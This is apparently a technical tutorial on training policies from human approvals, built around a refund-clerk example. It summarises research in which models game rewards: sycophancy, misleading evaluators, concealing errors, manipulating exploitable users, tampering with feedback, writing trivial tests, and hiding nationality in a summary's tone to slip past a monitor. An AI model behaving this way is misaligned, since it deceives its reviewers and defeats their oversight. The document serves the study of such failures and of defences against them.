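$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = s(1-s)(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2).$$

In the model, clerks' tendency to agree comes entirely from their ability to recognise good refunds, but clerks who miss the same things also agree. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when several people check the same machine suggestions, and in an approval queue everyone sees the same proposal on the same screen.

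For example, suppose 20% of refunds are unacceptable, half of them because of earlier refunds that don't appear on the clerks' screen. Every clerk approves all the refunds with these hidden problems, and each independently approves 20% of the other unacceptable refunds and all of the acceptable ones. The clerks' true false approval rate is 60%. However, the model fits the data perfectly with 90% of refunds acceptable and a false approval rate of 20%, because the hidden mistakes look exactly like acceptable refunds. Adding more clerks with the same screen would not change this. At least some reviewers need to see different evidence, or to decide on a refund before they see what the agent proposes.

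#### Random assignment

Giving each complaint to one clerk at random takes less work. In the earlier example, the strict clerk approved 50% of large refunds and the lenient one 80%. Those rates alone don't show who is closer to the truth, because the strict clerk may be turning down honest customers.

Testing a clerk on a few cases with known answers can settle much of this. Suppose the tests show that the strict clerk approves 90% of acceptable large refunds and 10% of unacceptable ones. Her approval rate of 50% then implies that half of the large refunds are acceptable, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The lenient clerk's 80% is therefore the average of her approval rates for acceptable and unacceptable refunds. Even if she approves every acceptable refund, she must also approve at least 60% of the unacceptable ones, which the shop can work out without testing her. The calculation fails if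 the strict clerk was more careful with the test cases than with ordinary complaints.

### A lenient reviewer or a good policy

The overall approval rate in a log is

$$A = b + (a-b)\,s,$$

where s is the share of the agent's proposals that are acceptable. The log shows A but not the three numbers on the right. Take the 97% approval rate for Claude Code prompts. It could mean that 97% of the requests were acceptable and users caught all the others. If users approved every acceptable request and 86.4% of the unacceptable ones, which is the rate in Anthropic's test, only 78% of the requests would have been acceptable. With a false approval rate of 94%, half of the requests could have been unacceptable. A million more approvals would measure A more precisely but could not rule out any of these explanations.

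Breaking the log down by context doesn't show whether the approvals were correct. If clerks approve 95% of refunds for broken glass, the customers may be honest, or the clerks may accept any photograph with cracks in it. A reward model can predict the 95% rate perfectly in either case.

Biechy and colleagues prove a result of this kind for people who learn from experience. Their user repeatedly chooses among several options and updates his beliefs after each success or failure. He perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ therefore seems to him to succeed with probability

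$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

With u = 0.9, v = 0.5 and μ = 0.6, ν is 0.74. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 74% of the time has the same experiences, forms the same beliefs and makes the same choices as the biased user, with the same probabilities. Someone who sees only the choices can't distinguish the two users, however long they watch. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, two trained classifiers and the theoretically best decision rule were right 50.0% of the time, to within 0.3 percentage points. An observer who also saw the real rewards could tell the users apart.

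The theorem doesn't apply directly to the clerk, because she judges proposals rather than choosing among options, but the equation and the difficulty are the same. The log needs some information about the truth from outside the approvals, such as known answers, a better-informed second opinion or later outcomes.

Deliberate interventions can also help with some biases. Biechy and colleagues studied *confirmation bias*, in which a person discounts failures that contradict what he already believes. They made an option fail repeatedly and observed whether the user gave it up. An unbiased user soon did, while a strongly biased one kept choosing it, and in their simulations 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types reliably. But the test cannot identify a user with a fixed bias who recognises every failure and overlooks some successes, because he responds to forced failures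 exactly as an unbiased user with lower success rates would. The researchers say that developers should not fabricate outcomes for real users, and that so many failures would drive people away.

A planted refund is more informative than a forced failure because the shop sees the clerk's verdict on it. The observer in the theorem sees only later choices and has to guess how the user perceived the failure. Planted cases require some honesty with reviewers. The shop can tell its clerks that the queue contains occasional tests without saying which cases are tests.

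Confirmation bias would also make b depend on the agent's record. A clerk who has approved a hundred good refunds in a row may discount the first warning signs in the next one, so her false approval rate could rise as the agent improves. If the shop keeps using an old estimate of b that is now too low, it will overestimate how good the agent is. It should measure the error rates again for each new version of the policy.

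Comparing two versions needs less information than judging either of them alone. The shop can send each complaint to the old or the new version at random and mix the proposals in one queue, without showing the clerk which version produced them. If her error rates are the same for both,

$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} = (a-b)(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}).$$

The version with the higher approval rate then makes a larger share of acceptable proposals, even if nobody knows a or b. With a − b = 0.48, a rise in the approval rate from 90% to 93% would mean that the share of acceptable proposals rose by about six percentage points. The comparison fails if the new version has learned to make the kinds of proposal that clerks approve by mistake.

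## What a policy learns when it is trained to be approved

Training a policy on a clerk's approvals changes the mix of proposals she sees, favouring the kinds of faulty proposals she approves by mistake. Her false approval rate can therefore rise even if her judgment stays the same, so correcting for her mistakes with a fixed error rate doesn't account for the effect of training.

Suppose the refund agent can write its proposals in two styles. The careful style lists the evidence on both sides, and the persuasive style argues confidently for whatever the agent proposes. The clerk approves 95% of correct proposals in either style. Careful proposals are correct 80% of the time, and she approves 30% of the wrong ones. Persuasive proposals are correct 70% of the time, and she approves 80% of the wrong ones. The approval rates are

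$$\begin{aligned}\text{careful:}\quad & 0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.3=0.82,\\ \text{persuasive:}\quad & 0.7\times 0.95+0.3\times 0.8=0.905.\end{aligned}$$

Training on approvals pushes the agent toward the worse style. If the agent starts with an even mix and comes to write only persuasive proposals, its approval rate rises from 86% to 90.5%, while the share of correct proposals falls from 75% to 70%. The clerk's false approval rate rises from 60% to 80%. The persuasive style would have the higher approval rate even if only 14% of its proposals were correct.

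If a developer measured the 60% before training and used it to correct the rewards, the persuasive style would still rank first, at 0.87 against 0.63. Using a separate error rate for each style gives 0.7 for the persuasive style and 0.8 for the other, which is the right order. But the developer would have to know in advance that style matters, and training can exploit differences between proposals that nobody thought to measure.

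### How optimisation amplifies a fault

The best-documented fault of this kind in chatbots is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much training changes any such behaviour. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that show the behaviour. In the notation used here, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β changes that share by

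$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average over the others. For the two styles, with approval rates as rewards and β = 0.1, m₁ is 2.34 times m₀. The persuasive style therefore grows from 50% of proposals to 70%.

The factor p(1 − p) keeps the increase small for behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. If only 1% of proposals were persuasive at first, the same training would raise the share to 2.3%. But developers who train on live feedback often repeat the process. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, the odds of a persuasive proposal multiply by 2.34 every time, and after ten rounds the share is 98%.

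Strong optimisation can also amplify a fault that the reward penalises on average. Suppose a quarter of all proposals are wrong. The reward model predicts an approval rate of 0.7 for every correct proposal, 0.5 for nine-tenths of the wrong ones and 1.0 for the rest, so wrong proposals average 0.55. Training with β = 1 lowers the share of wrong proposals from 25% to 23%, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 42%, because the exponential then gives far more weight to the few wrong proposals that score 1.0.

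Lambert describes this pattern as typical of *over-optimisation*, in which the training reward keeps climbing while real quality improves, peaks and then declines. The model does get better at what the reward measures, so the problem differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples.

A stronger KL penalty would help in the second example, where mild training improves the policy and only strong training harms it. But no value of β makes the careful style more common. Even with β = 0.5, the persuasive style grows from 50% to 54%. A stronger penalty also limits the useful things the policy can learn from the approvals.

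Lambert also lists a reward-model *ensemble* as a remedy. A developer might fit five reward models to different samples of the log and use the lowest prediction. If a wrong proposal scores 1.0 because of a quirk in one model, the other four will probably score it lower. But if the clerk really approves such proposals, all five models will learn to predict her approval.

The same limit applies to a common test for over-optimisation. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy on one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the policy's score on that model no longer carried over to the other. The test can show where a reward model misrepresents the people it learned from, but not the mistakes those people share, because both models learned from the same people.

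Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction. They find the policy closest to the normally trained one that is no more sycophantic than the starting policy, and show that subtracting a calculated penalty for agreement from the reward produces it. In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. The correction requires a way to detect the behaviour it penalises. Agreement with a stated belief is fairly easy to recognise, but a shop would first have to discover which features of a proposal make its clerk miss errors.

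### Evaluators misled by a trained policy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether training on approval-like rewards makes errors harder to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs.

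The question-answering models learned from one of two reward models, fitted either to human judgments of similar arguments or to general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward stood in for human checking because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for true correctness.

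The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers to the questions and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, were paid more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. Each comparison used 250 randomly chosen problems.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval rate | False approval rate, before and after | Wrong verdicts, before and after |
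|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in which problems the model failed can't explain the increase. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain it either, since they used the full three minutes for the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, wrong answers came with more convincing arguments, and wrong programs were harder to read. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

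An automatic check on the network's internal activity identified the bad programs in this experiment little better than guessing would. A similar method had detected bad programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code.

A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this applies to ordinary RLHF. It reports that the code gave the reward models only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage, so they could judge how plausible an argument sounded but had no way to check it. The model in training received only the first part of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. For programming, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem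 descriptions.

The critics reran the setting with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model that could take in the whole passage and reason before answering. They also gave the reward model the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but limited the information again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They say the original researchers consider the limited information part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

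The critique makes the experiment weak evidence about RLHF with well-informed reward models. But the experiment did measure increases in false approvals, and these show what can happen when whoever gives the reward lacks the evidence. Many approval screens put a reviewer in that position, for instance by showing only one line of a command. The models in the experiment often couldn't have found the right answer, but a refund agent usually has the order history, so it can also earn approval by being right.

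### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse missing evidence mathematically. Their reviewer sees only some of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. If G(s) is the true value of a series of events s, ordinary RLHF ends up maximising

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G(s')\;\big|\;\text{what the reviewer sees of } s\,\big],$$

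where the average runs over the events s′ that she considers possible. The reviewer overestimates the work by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by max(0, G − G_obs).

This illustration is based on one of their examples, with made-up values. A programming agent tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 and a failure with a visible error message is worth −4. A concealed failure is worse, at −5, because nobody knows there is anything to fix. When the reviewer sees an empty record, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent concealed a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore gives an empty record an expected value of −0.5.

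| | True average value | Average value as the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves errors visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent conceals errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

Training on the reviewer's judgments teaches the agent to conceal errors. Leaving errors visible would earn the agent more reward only if she put the chance of a concealed failure above 80%.

A very suspicious reviewer causes a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a reviewer who doubts that a silent run succeeded trains the agent to produce long records that she would rather not read. They call the two failures *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent raises the reviewer's average overestimate to look better, and *overjustification*, in which it lowers her average underestimate but does worse work as a result. They prove that if training on appearances produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, that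 policy must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that training on appearances would not have chosen. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees.

If developers knew what reviewers believed, they could include those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated reviewer. Standard training never found the best policy, while training with the correct beliefs found it in three tests. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback still fitted several reward functions. In the example above, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have concealed an error, so the reviewer's verdicts can't show how much she would mind concealment when the installation succeeds. Small errors in the assumed beliefs do little harm if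 the feedback identifies the reward, but nobody has a reliable model of what a real clerk infers from an empty field.

Giving the reviewer more evidence avoids having to model her beliefs. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved far fewer unsafe actions when prompts were fuller. Of the two writing styles, the careful one overtakes the persuasive one once the clerk's false approval rate for persuasive proposals falls from 80% to below about 52%, if nothing else changes. The critics' rerun of the question-answering experiment also supports providing better information, although they gave the full passage to a reward model and the policy rather than to a person.

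But the policy continues to be trained on approvals, now given by people using the new screen. If the shop adds the order history, errors visible there are rewarded less often, and the remaining false approvals come from errors the screen still doesn't show. AI systems can also help people check work by criticising it, writing tests or debating each other in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which AI models give the feedback. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments based on partial evidence with a few expensive ones based on all the evidence.

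### Policies that adapt to the person giving feedback

A policy that can tell reviewers apart can adapt its style to each of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, and their instructions led them to give some harmful or dishonest answers good ratings. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and politics.

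Within a few rounds, the chatbot was giving such answers. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations easy to exploit and the rest sensible. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from context and behaved harmfully only with them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who reads 100 random conversations from such a system has a 13% chance of seeing no exploitable user.

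Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped falsely reporting success and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

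The experiment shows what training does with exploitable feedback but not how common such feedback is, because the researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of the four settings is unrealistic. They also note that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. An approval agent falls between these two cases. A personal assistant has the same reviewer every day, while the shop can keep the clerk's identity out of the agent's input and use it only to correct the rewards. The time of day might still reveal to the agent who is on duty.

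### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

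The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, since they sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison with and without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

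The warning signs before release came from expert testers whose judgments didn't feed into the reward, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their reactions. A live trial that counts thumbs-up ratings has the same weakness as a reward based on them, so it won't reveal the errors that this weakness causes. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will block a release over behavioural problems even if user trials look positive.

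### Flawed rewards in Cursor's Composer

Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands, on the reactions of programmers at work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated to March 2026 by the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS) describes a training cycle that can produce a new version of the model every five hours, and two ways in which the model exploited mistakes in its reward.

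At first, the training software discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as the program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were not penalized. Under a reward scheme like Tab's, with 0.75 for success and −0.25 for failure, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success gives an average reward of −0.15, so any action that keeps the reward at 0 is better. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

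The second flaw led Composer to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. The developers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely in live training than in simulation, but also easier to catch, because real users complain when the model doesn't do its job. They see every exploit as a bug report. That is plausible for broken calls and missing edits, which people notice. But a wrong edit that looks right produces no complaint and raises the reward, so the monitoring would not flag it. Live tests of Composer 1.5 showed a 2.28% increase in edits that stayed in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up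 messages, but edits may stay either because they are good or because nobody has found the fault yet.

### Waiting for the outcome

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post about the withdrawn update, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The shop's equivalent is to wait for disputes before it finalizes the reward. Suppose it later discovers a share d of the wrong proposals that the clerk approved, and lowers their reward from 1 to 0. The average reward becomes 0.82 − 0.06d for the careful style and 0.905 − 0.24d for the persuasive one, so the careful style earns more once d exceeds about 47%. If the shop lowers the reward to −1 instead, that threshold falls to about 24%.

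This assumes that the shop finds errors equally often in both styles. If the persuasive agent also writes to the customers, its messages might prevent complaints about wrong decisions just as they prevent rejections by the clerk. The shop would do better to check outcomes that the agent's wording can't affect, such as whether the returned kettle was broken.

Waiting also slows training. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour, but a refund dispute can take two months, and by then the policy that made the proposal may have been replaced. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback after showing them simulated consequences, which avoids the wait but makes the reward depend on how accurate the simulation is.

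Later ratings aren't necessarily better. In the risky-choices setting of Williams and colleagues, simulated users gave some of their ratings after acting on the chatbot's advice. Their immediate experience was pleasant, so the ratings rewarded harmful advice. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions are associated with users staying longer, but they warn that a reward model for those reactions, used alone, mainly captures a positive tone. A customer may also keep coming back to the shop because it keeps paying their false claims.

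## Training designs that limit a policy's influence over its own approval

Apart from writing persuasive proposals, a refund agent can influence its own approval in two ways. An action can change the feedback on that same action, for example by altering the record that the clerk reviews. An early action can also lead to an undeserved approval later, for example when the agent leaves a customer's earlier refunds out of a case summary and then proposes another refund. Researchers designed a training method called decoupled approval to counter the first problem and one called MONA to counter the second, and neither requires anyone to notice the manipulation.

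### Decoupled approval

Suppose the agent pays small refunds immediately, and the clerk scores them afterwards from 0 to 1. She gives full refunds 0.9 and half refunds 0.6. Because of a software bug, marking a case as "priority" adds 0.5 to any score she enters. A half refund with the priority mark gets 1.1, so ordinary training reinforces it more than an unmarked full refund.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the score before the action happens, as approval prompts already do. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider this impractical as a general training method, because a person would have to answer before every step. Their alternative lets the reviewer answer later:

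1. The policy draws an action a, and the agent executes it.
2. The policy independently draws another action k, using the same probabilities.
3. The reviewer scores k, judging how good it would have been in that situation.
4. The training update makes k more or less probable according to the score. The executed action gets no credit.

If the agent chooses equally often between a plain full refund and a marked half refund, the recorded scores are:

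| Action the clerk scores | Agent executed the full refund | Agent executed the marked half refund | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Marked half refund | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.85 |

Ordinary training always scores the executed action, so the only possible scores are 0.9 and 1.1. With decoupling, the bug raises both average scores by 0.25, so the full refund keeps its true lead of 0.3.

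The same cancellation happens in the policy gradient. Write δ(k) for the clerk's true score and c(a) for the amount that the executed action adds to it. Because the policy draws a and k independently, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c(a))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid x)\big].$$

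The last factor is the sum of π∇log π over all actions, which equals the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities. That gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. This leaves the update that the policy would have received without tampering. The cancellation holds only on average, so tampering still makes individual updates noisier.

### Conditions for decoupling to work

The proof requires that tampering add the same amount whichever action the reviewer scores. A yes-or-no approval can't satisfy this exactly, because a yes is already the highest score. Suppose the priority mark instead turns every verdict into an approval. In the example, the full refund's approval rate is then 95% and the marked half refund's is 80%. The full refund still ranks higher, as it should, but the gap has halved. If the agent marked every case, all verdicts would be approvals and the policy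 would learn nothing from them.

Decoupling can fail if an action raises only its own score. Suppose the mark adds 0.5 only when the clerk is scoring a marked half refund. The marked half refund then averages 0.6 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the agent executes it, and it scores higher than the full refund once p exceeds 0.6. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still works if the policy rarely chooses such actions, but they leave the question to later work.

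They also assume that the reviewer scores accurately and takes long-term consequences into account. Decoupling makes this harder because she has to imagine what would have followed an action that nobody took. The shop also can't check her score against a later dispute. If the clerk has to approve refunds before payment, decoupling gives her two decisions per complaint, one on the real proposal and one for training.

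Combining feedback from several versions of the policy creates a further problem. Suppose an old version chose the marked half refund 10% of the time and a new one chooses it 90% of the time, with equal numbers of cases from each. Most scores for that action then come from the new version, which also executes it most of the time and so inflates most of those scores. In the pooled data, the marked half refund averages 1.01 and the full refund 0.99, even though the full refund leads by 0.3 within each version. Weighting each score by the inverse of the probability that the policy drew the scored action restores that lead.

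Uesato and colleagues found this effect in *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They ran each variant 100 times on a small problem with one honest action and one tampering action. With decoupling and importance weights, the honest action had the higher estimated value more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. With decoupling alone, this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

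### Experiments with decoupled approval

The main experiment used a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The room also held two blocks that the agent could push or carry, and the distance between the blocks encoded the feedback. For approval-based training, a network that had learned from protected rewards served as the reviewer. It did not explicitly penalise tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
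|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

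Much of the improvement came before decoupling was added. All the approval-based agents used *myopic optimisation*, which trains each action only on its own feedback. Without decoupling, they tampered with the blocks when these lay on their way to the apples but didn't detour to reach them. Decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering to 6%, the same level as the agent with protected rewards, which presumably disturbed the blocks by accident.

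An agent trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. The detector caught every case of tampering when the researchers tested it on a separate agent. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages of two runs. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps with a simulated reviewer that always answered, which is more feedback than any human reviewer could supply. The experiment shows that the method can be combined with large neural networks, but it doesn't show that people can give useful scores to actions that didn't happen.

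### MONA

Approving each action before it runs, or decoupling it, doesn't remove the reward for preparing a later approval. Suppose the agent first writes a case summary for the clerk and then proposes a refund, and that each step earns its average approval rate:

| Summary | Approval of the summary | Approval of the later refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Leaves out earlier refunds | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.75 |

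Ordinary training favours the incomplete summary because the later approval more than makes up for the lower score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*, meaning that an undesired strategy earns a high total through at least two steps, neither of which would have been enough alone. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, the two methods choose the action that maximises

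$$\begin{aligned}\text{ordinary training:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(x_j,a_j)\Big],\\ \text{MONA:}\quad & r^{I}(x_i,a_i)+r^{A}(x_i,a_i),\end{aligned}$$

where T is the last step, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the reviewer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The ordinary sum includes everything the agent later receives. MONA's objective contains only the current step, so the incomplete summary earns 0.8 and loses to the complete one. The refund that follows is still part of training, but its approval no longer rewards the summary. Ordinary discounting would have the same effect here only with γ below about 0.29.

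Myopic optimisation alone would produce an agent that never takes actions whose benefits come later. Asking a customer for a photograph, for example, brings no immediate reward, so the clerk has to recognise the request's value and approve it. TAMER and COACH also trained each action on a person's judgment of that action. Farquhar and colleagues add an analysis of how this affects multi-step reward hacking.

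MONA requires little new code. The program cuts each recorded run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the reward and then applies the usual policy-gradient update.

### The three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its programs passed more of the hidden, high-quality tests.

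The model already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement, so the researchers had told it that it was a bad programmer. The reward also penalised long programs, which favoured trivial solutions. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often this fault appears in normal training.

In the loan environment, the model summarised an application and then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct label every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

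The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants, whose loans were labelled as accepted, and doubtfully for English ones. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, yet the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

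The last environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earned a reward of 1, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original project's released data. Agents given ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA never exploited it and did the intended task in 99.9%. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a policy that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to stop.

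MONA earned less measured reward in all three environments, but its true performance wasn't worse in any of them. We can infer little from this about how much MONA would reduce performance in ordinary work, because the researchers designed each environment so that the extra reward came from undesired behaviour. They also tried an auction environment in which ordinary training was supposed to teach two agents to collude, but the agents didn't learn to, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion.

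### How the reviewer arrives at an approval

MONA's protection depends on where r^A comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possible sources, listed here roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The reviewer predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Excludes plans that she couldn't carry out |
| The reviewer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Her prediction may be wrong |
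| A stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, predicts for her | May foresee a high reward without mentioning that a trick produces it |
| The reviewer finishes the task herself, and the result counts | The agent can nudge her into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the result counts | The agent can use any trick that works in the simulation |
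| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the result counts | Same incentive as ordinary training |

The main experiments used the reviewer's prediction of how useful an action would be. She gives it without seeing what the agent does next.

Relying on observed outcomes restores the original incentive because the outcome contains the later approvals. Suppose the clerk waits to see how each case goes and sets r^A to the discounted reward that the agent actually collected afterwards. On average,

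$$r^{I}(x_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(x_j,a_j)\Big]$$

is the ordinary return again. In the summary example, the incomplete version goes back to earning 1.75 and the complete one 1.5, although the program still trains on one step at a time.

An agent can still influence its own approval when someone else finishes the task. In a variant of the loan experiment, the agent wrote a summary, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later behaviour, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality in its decisions.

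Waiting for disputes before finalising a reward has the same weakness, because it rewards earlier steps that made a dispute less likely for the wrong reasons. A shop could instead use disputes to teach its clerks which refunds tend to go wrong, and have them judge new proposals without waiting for the result. If the agent could shape those disputes, it would still have some influence, but much less than if each outcome directly rewarded the steps before it.

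### Replacing exact approval with learned approval

In the camera environment, approval was an exact calculation of how well the intended strategy would do from each position. Developers of real systems would probably need a model fitted to human judgments instead. Heath tested a simple version with two classifiers, one predicting the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of exploiting the camera. Approval was the difference between the two predictions.

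The best learned version never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. Heath attributes the gap to insufficient training. This run had 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Most settings had only one run. The figures for exact approval came from the released data, so Heath didn't train the two versions under equal conditions.

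An agent that usually fails at the task may also fail to block the camera, so the absence of exploitation doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Longer training could make the agent competent or teach it to exploit errors in the classifiers.

### Long plans and surprising strategies

The steps that a reviewer judges under MONA can be too small or too large. If a programmer judges each command in a run of two hundred separately, she may not be able to tell whether command 37 is useful. If she judges the whole plan as one step, MONA doesn't prevent a trick spread over several commands, because the trick happens within that step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the reviewer can judge accurately.

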